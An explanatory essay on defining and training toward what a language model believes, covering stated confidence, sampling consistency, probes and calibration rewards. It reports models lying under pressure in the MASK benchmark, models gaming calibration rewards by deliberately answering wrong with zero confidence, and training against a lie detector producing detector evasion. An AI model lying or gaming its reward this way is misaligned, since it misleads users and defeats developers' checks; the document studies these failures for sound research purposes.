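# Defining what a language model believes, for use as a training target

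## What it means for a language model to believe something, and why to train on it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. People mostly use language models to get answers and to get work done, and developers want the answers to be honest, meaning that the model believes what it tells users. Training a model to be honest in this sense requires a *belief measure*, a procedure that takes a model and a claim and returns a number for how strongly the model believes the claim. The measure becomes a *training target* when training pushes the model to raise or match that number. Researchers have several belief measures, which can give different results for the same model, and a measure that works well for monitoring a model can fail when training rewards it.

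### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain how a model processes the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers in sequence. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then updates every list. The numbers computed along the way are called *activations*. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write text, software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

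A yes-or-no question works the same way. The model puts some probability on "yes" and some on "no", and a random draw settles which word the user sees. So a model can give different answers to the same question a minute apart though nothing inside it has changed. (Whether the probability of the word "yes" is also the model's degree of belief is a separate matter.)

Those probabilities come first from pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to make the real next token in billions of passages more likely. Reinforcement learning comes later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a version in which the model being trained, called the *policy*, receives a prompt and writes a reply. A scoring procedure gives the whole reply one number, the reward, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop repeats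 with new prompts.

Developers usually add a cost for straying too far from the model they started with, the *reference*. This cost is the *KL penalty*, and with it the policy maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL is the sum, over all replies, of the policy's probability for the reply times log(policy's probability ÷ reference's probability). It is zero when the two models behave identically. The setting β fixes the price of moving away. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it in its account of the method, the policy pays for making likely what the reference found unlikely. The price is very uneven. Raising "yes" from 60% to 90% costs 0.23 units of KL, while raising an answer from 2% to 90% costs 3.2. Even complete certainty costs only 0.51 if the reference already stood at 60%. The penalty therefore does much to stop a model from adopting strange answers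 and rather little to stop it from becoming sure of an answer it was already leaning towards.

### Truth, belief and statement

To tell whether a model's false answer is a mistake or a lie, we need to know what the model believes. Suppose a model answers no to the question "Is Lake Baikal deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" The correct answer is yes, since Baikal is the deepest lake in the world and Tanganyika is the second deepest. The model may believe that Tanganyika is deeper. Or it may believe that Baikal is deeper, but answer no because the user has just insisted on Tanganyika and training has rewarded it for agreeing with users. Checking the answer against an encyclopedia would show that it is false, but not which explanation is right.

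Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this distinction. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when it states something that differs from its belief, intending the listener to accept it. They first asked each model about a claim under pressure, for instance in a role that gave it a reason to mislead, and took the answer as its statement. To find its belief, they asked a neutral question about the same claim three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and recorded "no belief" if the answers were inconsistent. Across 27 models, all now old, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), and a test of factual correctness would have shown only the improvement in accuracy.

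The comparison also catches a case that fact-checking misses. A model that wrongly believes the answer is Tanganyika, but says Baikal to please the user, has given a true answer dishonestly. Rewarding true answers would reinforce that habit, which is one reason to use belief as a target. Another is that the people training the model often don't know the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the claim that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. Nobody can supply the correct answer for claims like this, and users would very much like to know what a well-read model thinks. A perfectly honest model can still be wrong, for example by sincerely answering Tanganyika.

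Using a model's answer to a neutral question to determine its belief assumes that the belief stays the same when the context changes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give good reasons to doubt this. They told Google's model Gemini, in its instructions, that it was a different model called Qwen, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise under normal conditions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest error. In one of the MASK scenarios, Gemini played a guard lying to the President and wrote stage directions between the lines of dialogue, which looks more like fiction than deceit. A model's answers can therefore differ between two contexts because it is lying, because its belief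 has changed or because it is playing a role, and the difference alone does not show which.

### What would count as a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein think a language model's behavior is weak evidence of what it believes. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, or by paying them under a scoring rule that makes honest probability reports the most profitable, but a language model has no use for money. Researchers do have complete access to its activations, though. So Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal representation would have to be like to count as a belief, and they give four criteria, each a matter of degree.

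The first is *accuracy*. On settled questions that the model ought to know, the representation should mostly be right: true for "Paris is the capital of France", false for "Penguins can fly". This is a weak test because on settled questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a *probe*, a small separate model that reads activations, which classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. Its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", so it was not detecting truth.

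*Coherence* requires the representation to treat equivalent claims alike and to respect logic. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it is not. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to one. Coherence is not enough to identify belief, because many other properties are also coherent, such as whether most Westerners think a claim is true.

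They use *uniformity* to mean that one method of decoding should work across subjects. If a probe reads truth from the activations for sentences about the sizes of numbers but fails on sentences about the locations of cities, it has not found a general representation of truth. They acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity, citing Marks and Tegmark, who found that the pattern marking truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

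The last requirement is *use*, meaning that the model has to act on the representation. Suppose a prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If a researcher then pushes the activations that encode "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends the newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it had been relying on the belief. For training, use looks like the most important of the four requirements. A representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting what the model does, and rewarding the model based on such a representation would have no obvious way of making it more honest.

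Some researchers doubt that language models have any beliefs to measure. The simplest objection is that a language model only predicts sequences of words, so it cannot really know or believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was optimized for with how it does it. Evolution optimized humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them leave descendants.

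In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise the worry that a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one is not. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model are there to match the training text, so a false state that matches the text well is not defective, and by this standard none of these states are beliefs. They argue that later training can change this, because rewarding truthfulness selects the model's internal states for truthfulness and so makes truth part of what they are for. If that is right, training on truth may be part of what gives a model beliefs.

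A developer can start work without settling this argument. Smith and colleagues adopt a pragmatic definition that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder adds a necessary restriction that the beliefs and choices used in the prediction must make reasonable sense together, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires can explain any behavior.

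Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts per case, some asking how likely a fact was and others asking for a decision that ought to depend on it. They inferred a single number, the supposed degree of belief, from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest, allowing only simple relationships in which a stronger belief makes the matching action more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weak models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the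 models believe anything. This objection matters little for training, which only needs a quantity that ties a model's words to its other behavior, and capable models appear to have one.

Their experiment also suggests that a belief measure describes a model together with the text in front of it. They had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A developer who trains on a belief measure therefore has to choose what text the model will see before it answers.

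### One question, four readings

The table gives four made-up readings for one model on the claim that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika.

| Belief measure | How to take the reading | Reading for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct | 90% |
| Sampling consistency | Ask the identical question ten times and count | 6 of 10 |
| Paraphrase consistency | Ask five differently worded versions and count | 3 of 5 |
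| Linear probe | Compute a weighted sum of activations, fitted in advance to tell true from false | 0.55 |

All four results favor yes, but they differ in how strongly. The first suggests the model is nearly certain, while the other three put it close to even odds. The second and third both come to 60%, but repeating one question shows how much the answer depends on random sampling, while rewording it ("Is Tanganyika the shallower of the two?") shows how much it depends on phrasing. A model could be perfectly consistent on the first of these tests and very inconsistent on the second. The estimates are also imprecise because the counts are small. A model whose underlying rate is anywhere between about 30% and 80% might well give six in ten.

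The 90% may be the outlier, and the model may be overconfident. But the model could also hold a fairly firm belief that short answers express badly, or the probe could have tracked something other than truth, as the one with the negated sentences did. Three low readings are grounds for rejecting the high one only if there is some independent reason to trust them.

### What a reward can change

Suppose the developer decides that the 90% is too high, and rewards the model for stating a confidence close to its sampling consistency. After training, the two numbers match. This could have happened in at least three ways.

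It may be that only the model's *statements* have changed, which is what the developer wanted. The model now says 60% where it used to say 90%, and it hedges to the same degree in ordinary conversation, but its sampled answers, its answers to reworded questions and its activations have not changed.

Training may instead have changed the *belief*. The model still says 90%, but it now answers yes nine times in ten, holds to yes under every rewording, and relies on that answer when someone asks which lake needs the longer sounding line. The reward is just as high, because it depends only on whether the stated confidence matches the belief, whichever of the two changed. The new belief happens to be true here, but the same process would have strengthened a false one. Training can change beliefs, though not reliably. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which training on made-up documents sometimes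 implanted a false belief and sometimes failed to, particularly if the belief was implausible.

The remaining possibility is that training changed only the measure. The model might write "60%" whenever a prompt asks for a percentage but still tell users that Baikal is "definitely" deeper. It might answer "yes" ten times in the training format but give inconsistent answers in other formats. If the target is a probe, the activations might shift until the probe's score improves while every answer stays the same. These are cases of *gaming*, in which the score improves without the change it was supposed to measure. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Cundy and Gleave in which training with a lie detector produced either honesty or evasion of the detector, depending on the training setup.

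The trained number looks the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires checking things the reward did not depend on, such as the other belief measures, conversation outside the training format, and decisions that depend on the claim. This takes particular care with verbalized confidence, because that measure is itself a statement, and honest reporting differs from gaming only in whether the rest of what the model says and does is consistent with the new number.

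### Why a good measure can be a bad target

The general problem is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern.

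This can happen without anyone cheating. People judge a measure on the replies a model ordinarily gives, but training searches for replies that score well, including kinds that were too rare to affect that judgment. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example with three possible answers. The model initially gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward combines true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third answer, giving scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward is a decent measure on the model's ordinary output, since it ranks the two common answers correctly and the worst one rarely appears, but it scores the worst answer highest.

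One can add the KL penalty to these numbers and work out what happens. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescales so that the total is one. Lowering β means optimizing harder:

| Penalty strength β | Share of the third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
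| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimization helps a good deal because it mostly shifts weight from the second answer to the first, but stronger optimization finds the third. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the same rise and fall with actual language models. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained against imperfect copies of it. The fixed model's score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones. Here the model does get better at what the reward measures, but that isn't quite the goal.

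The KL penalty delays the decline but does not prevent it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites a proof that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, some policy earns an arbitrarily high reward at a low penalty while doing badly on the true goal. Most belief measures return a number between 0 and 1, which rules out errors of that size, though the raw output of a linear probe has no upper limit. The decline can also happen without extreme errors, as in the three-answer case, where all rewards lie between 0.48 and 0.64. The average reward rises at every step down the table, so a developer watching only the average reward would see steady progress while true quality fell from 0.86 to 0.40.

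## Belief as the confidence a model states

The most direct way to find out how strongly a model believes something is to ask it, as in the Lake Baikal example, where the model stated 90%. Getting this *verbalized confidence* takes one short reply, whereas measuring consistency takes many, and anyone can read the result. It requires no access to token probabilities or activations, which most deployed models do not expose. It also works for any claim that can be put into words, including forecasts that nobody can check yet.

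A model might write "90%" after an answer only because people often write such things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced where a model's stated confidence comes from. The researchers had Google's open model Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence by choosing from categories such as "almost certain". The activations that drove the rating appeared first at the token right after the answer, and only in later layers at the position where the model writes the rating. When the researchers copied the activations at that earlier token from a question where the model was unsure into one where it was sure, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The activations there also explained a substantial part of the variation in ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not.

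So Gemma seems to assess its answer while producing it and to use that assessment when asked how confident it is. Its stated confidence is rough, since a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one only about 71% of the time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise describes stated confidence as losing some of the information in a richer internal state. But supporters of this measure can accept rough numbers at first, as long as the model has an internal assessment to report and can be trained to report it accurately.

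### Why the truthful number scores best

Economists' scoring rules work by paying people, and in reinforcement learning the reward can take the place of the money.

The scoring rule should be a *proper scoring rule*, one whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which squares the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Using the absolute difference without squaring it would reward exaggeration. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60%, but only 0.40 for stating 100%.

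Let p be the probability that the answer is right and q the confidence the model states. The Brier score is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability.

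Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) on this rule. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. On average that comes to

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, stating q = p still gives the best average score. That score is p², which grows with p, so a truthful model always does better by giving the answer that is more likely to be right. If the Baikal answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% scores 0.27 on average and stating 60% scores 0.36. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.64 if the model stated 80%.

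Damani and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited information can be uncertain whether Baikal is deeper, even though it either is or isn't, so the "true" probability p need not be 0 or 1. In practice, p is something like the share of right answers among all cases that look the same to the model.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects rewards of this kind to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold announced in advance. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Stating a confidence of 60% amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 60% and leaving a blank in the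 rest. Averaging the scores over all thresholds, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each, gives exactly the RLCR reward. Overstating confidence therefore means answering in some quizzes where the expected score is negative, and understating it means leaving a blank in some where the expected score is positive.

### Two rewards that a model can game

RLCR needs to reward both accuracy and calibration. Suppose a developer is satisfied with a model's accuracy and rewards only calibration, with the negative Brier score. If the model gives an answer that has a 60% chance of being right and honestly states 60% confidence, its average reward is −0.24. If it instead gives an obviously wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it gets the maximum reward of 0, because its stated confidence is exactly right.

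Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero and its measured calibration was perfect. They could prevent this collapse by applying the calibration reward only to the part of the reply where the model discusses and states its confidence, and not to the answer.

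Adding a reward for correctness does not always help. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. It pays ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, both zero or negative, and some developers like it because its penalty for certainty in a wrong answer has no limit. With 1 added for a right answer, an honest model earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A surely wrong answer at 0% earns ln 1, or 0. So on any question where the model's best answer has less than roughly a 65% chance of being right, it would do better to get the question wrong on purpose.

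| Answer and stated confidence | Calibration alone (Brier) | Correctness plus logarithmic score | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% likely, stated at 30% | −0.21 | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| 60% likely, stated at 60% | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| 90% likely, stated at 90% | −0.09 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The problem arises when a model gives a right answer with low stated confidence. If it states 1% and is right, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, far more than the bonus of 1 for correctness. A bonus of 5 would offset that penalty but not the penalty of 6.9 at a stated confidence of 0.1%, and no fixed bonus is large enough for every case. The Brier penalty is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough.

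The reward for correctness is only just large enough to prevent this. A developer who cares a lot about calibration might count the Brier score twice. An honest answer with probability p of being right then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative for any p below one half, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues give a simple test for any proper scoring rule whose reward rises with confidence for right answers and falls for wrong ones. As the stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer must still earn at least as much as a wrong one.

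Both examples assume that the model can produce an answer it knows is wrong. This is easy on an open question, where "banana" is nearly always wrong. But if the question is yes-or-no and the scoring software accepts only those two words, a model that is 60% sure of "yes" has no worse answer than "no", which still has a 40% chance of being right. A reward for calibration alone then gives both answers the same score, while a reward for correctness plus the logarithmic score gives "yes" a higher one. A developer who trains only on true-or-false claims is therefore fairly safe from this trick.

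Even if a reward can be gamed in theory, a model may never learn to do so in training. Damani and colleagues first tested the logarithmic reward on a toy task, in which the model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer "−1" with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. Under the logarithmic reward it did so almost every time, and its accuracy was zero, while a model trained with the Brier version got 34.4% right. When they used the logarithmic reward on real trivia questions, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and they saw no sign of gaming. A year later, Tan and colleagues did find gaming on realistic datasets, but it was selective, with the model giving up on some questions and still trying on others. Selective gaming is more worrying in practice than a collapse to zero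 accuracy, because any developer would notice the collapse.

### What RLCR achieves

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 trivia questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In each reply the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training used 32 replies per question and no KL penalty. A comparison model received only the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems.

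They report two measures of the stated numbers. *Expected calibration error* sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between the confidence in each bin and the share of right answers there, so zero is perfect. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Judging a model takes both measures, because a model that is right 63% of the time and states 63% for every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

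| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trivia: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trivia: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
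| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only on correctness stated a confidence between 90% and 100% nearly every time, and its AUROC on trivia was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is expected when a lucky guess gets the same reward as knowledge. RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69.

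On unfamiliar questions, however, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training. RLCR roughly halved the original error, but the remaining average gap of 21 to 25 percentage points is still large. Averages can also make a bad method look good. On one of the unfamiliar datasets, every method got about 90% of the answers right, so the model that always states 85% to 100% confidence looked well calibrated by coincidence.

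The reward seems to matter more for calibration than the written analysis does. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its calibration error on trivia only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

One test of whether the trained number is a better measure of belief is coherence. If a model gives several incompatible answers to one question across repeated samples, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. On trivia questions like those in training, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 1, which means the model was giving high confidence to answers that cannot all be true, though it did so less than the correctness-only model. The RLCR model also stated similar numbers when it analyzed the same answer several times. This is decent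 evidence that training did more than teach the model to print a plausible percentage.

However, all tests of the RLCR model used the same confidence format as its training. They don't show whether a model that writes 0.6 in the confidence field would also hedge in ordinary conversation, so training may have changed only how the model fills in that field. The reward also requires a known answer. A model can state its confidence in a forecast for 2050, but developers can't score it today, and training on trivia helps only if the calibration it teaches carries over to such forecasts.

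The results also depend on the starting model. With OLMo-2, another open model of similar size, training on trivia gave a calibration error of 0.09 under RLCR and 0.38 under the ordinary reward. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, a much smaller improvement.

### Stated values collapse onto a few numbers

In 2026, two groups found that models state very few different confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counted "effective levels", where a model that states 90% half the time and 95% the other half has two. Qwen3-8B had fewer than ten after each of several kinds of training on mathematics and code, including RLCR. A user who wanted to act only on answers above some level of confidence would have had 15 possible cut-offs with the RLCR model on mathematics and 12 on code.

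Models, like people, use round numbers, and this does harm because right and wrong answers share the same few values. A coarse scale would do little harm if right answers got 90% and wrong ones 40%. Fan and colleagues showed that the probabilities the models gave to different digits held more information than the single number they wrote. They averaged all the digits a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, and used that average in place of the written number. For a model trained only on correctness in mathematics, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 with no further training.

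The scoring rule may be partly responsible. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 50% and 70% equally often. Its average confidence is correct, but its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse per answer than if it always stated 60%, because variance in the stated confidence adds to the score. This pushes the model towards one fixed number for each situation, but it does not explain why different situations end up with the same number.

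Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning of this sort is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns only from replies the current model produces, so it can't reinforce low confidence values that the model never states. They sampled ten replies per question from three open models before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below one half, and the models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

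Even when the model does write it occasionally, the correction is weak. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards a value equals

(probability of stating the value) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model states 95% confidence in 98 samples out of 100 and 30% in the other two. The truthful value has a large advantage, 0.41, but the model rarely states it, so the push towards it is only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.21, about thirteen times as strong. With eight samples per question, the model would never state 30% on about 85% of questions like this one. A KL penalty would make the problem worse, because it heavily penalizes making rare outputs common, but the problem exists without it.

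When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, the calibration error fell during training, but the AUROC did not improve. They think the model was shifting probability among a few confidence values it used often to get the average right. When they compared two mathematics tests of very different difficulty, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder one, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Across eight mathematics tests, however, the finished model had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained one.

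This contrasts with the original RLCR results, where the trained model used the whole range from 0 to 1 and often stated values between 0.4 and 0.8. The data may explain some of the difference, since two-thirds of those trivia questions lacked information the model needed. The starting model probably matters too. The original experiment began with a model that had only been pre-trained, and RLCR did much less for Qwen3-8B even in its inventors' own tests. If so, developers should check which values their model already states before relying on a scoring rule to correct them.

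### Remedies

A model that never states low confidence can be taught to do so before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40% of the answers to a question were right, the right ones got a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. They then trained the model to state these targets, using equally many examples of each value. The model imitated the reasoning only from right answers, so that it would learn to give wrong answers low confidence without learning the faulty reasoning behind them. RLCR then started from a model that already used the whole confidence scale. This warm-up improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. Without reinforcement learning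 afterwards, it worked less well, and on unfamiliar questions it made the model slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second number, its confidence that its *reasoning* is correct. It then subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is the squared gap between the two confidences, which discourages the model from claiming to be sure of an answer while doubting its reasoning. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is the square of the confidence in the reasoning. Each penalty has an adjustable weight.

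The combined reward is no longer proper. Stating a lower confidence in the reasoning reduces the penalty for wrong answers, and the other penalty then pulls down the confidence in the answer too. With both weights set to 1, the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward is p ÷ (1 + p(1 − p)), so a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right should state 48%. Since trained models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, lowering their stated confidence could improve measured calibration there without making them any better at judging their answers. But this can't fully explain the gains. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the truthful confidence is still optimal, and that version had the lowest calibration error in Lee and Lee's tests on unfamiliar questions, 0.15 against 0.20 for RLCR. Presumably the second number also changes how the model learns.

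A developer can train a model to be cautious with a reward that is still highest, on average, when the model states its true probability of being right. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 60%, overstating it by 20 points lowers the expected reward about twice as much as understating it by 20. Under the Brier score, the two errors lower it equally. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalized less.

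Fan and colleagues go furthest, since they stop asking for a written number. Their method is called CREDO, for "confidence readout". They add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one meaning high confidence and one meaning low. When the model reaches the place where its confidence should go, software looks at the probabilities of these two tokens and computes

confidence = P(high) ÷ (P(high) + P(low))

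If the model gives "high" a probability of 0.3 and "low" a probability of 0.1, its confidence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. This calculation involves no random sampling, and the result can take any value between 0 and 1.

When the model writes its confidence as a number, the training algorithm can score only the numbers the model happens to write. If the model writes "90%", the algorithm can't tell that "70%" would have scored better until the model writes that instead. The readout, by contrast, is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so the algorithm can calculate directly which way to move it and how strongly. The target is again halfway between the outcome and the model's success rate on the question. CREDO also gives extra weight to answers where confidence and outcome disagree most, on the theory that the model can learn more from confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

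All three groups trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and each compared its own remedy with plain RLCR. They used different training problems and tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 65.3% → 67.2% |
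| RL-ARC | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.76 → 0.83 | 66.0% → 66.1% |
| CREDO | 0.16 → 0.10 | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.83 → 0.93 | 68.2% → 75.2% |

CREDO shows the largest gains in AUROC and accuracy on mathematics, while the warm-up shows the largest drop in calibration error on unfamiliar tasks. The direct calculation seems essential to CREDO's results. When Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them through the reward alone, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.26. They also attached a separate predictor, which did not influence the answers, to a model trained only on correctness. Its calibration error was close to CREDO's on mathematics (0.11 against 0.09 in the same run) but much higher on code (0.13 against 0.05).

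But CREDO loses some of the advantages of stated confidence, because it requires access to token probabilities and the model no longer states a number. A token's score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and the readout depends only on the difference between two such scores, so CREDO is close to a linear probe that developers train together with the model. Training rewards the written analysis for the readout's accuracy, whether or not the analysis agrees with the readout. A model could therefore do well with a readout of 60% and an analysis that expresses no doubt, and a user who saw only the text would be more confident than the readout warrants.

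## Belief as the answer a model keeps giving

A model's stated confidence is only as reliable as its ability to describe itself. A developer can avoid relying on that ability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If a model answers that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika in 97 samples out of 100, the developer can naturally conclude that the model believes this, whatever confidence it would state.

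The count estimates how likely the model is to give each answer. Like stated confidence, it requires neither the correct answers nor access to the model's internals. But counting can reveal differences that stated confidence does not show. Even if a model's stated confidence is 95% on every question, it may give the same answer every time to some questions and different answers each time to others.

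### From token probabilities to strength of belief

Hofweber and colleagues gauge how strongly a model believes p by how likely it is to assent when asked "Is it the case that p?" They call this link between probability and belief the *Minimal Assent Connection*. They admit that at first sight the two seem unrelated, since the model's probabilities are for the next token, while people believe whole claims.

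Suppose that after the question about Baikal the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45. That number is too low as a measure of belief, because the model might also assent with "indeed" or "sure". Adding those brings the total to, say, 0.48. This is still too low, because the model might avoid the question altogether, for example by replying that an AI cannot address such matters. If evasions take up 0.20 and all the ways of saying no take up 0.32, the evasions should drop out of the calculation. The strength of belief, or *credence*, is then

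credence = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

which comes to 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 60%. Counting only the words "yes" and "no" gives a quick approximation.

Hofweber and colleagues leave replies like "I am quite sure that p" out of both lists. A model should say it is sure only if its credence is high, and we can't test whether it follows this rule if its credence depends partly on how often it says it is sure. They also don't require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to one, so a model can have credences that are incoherent.

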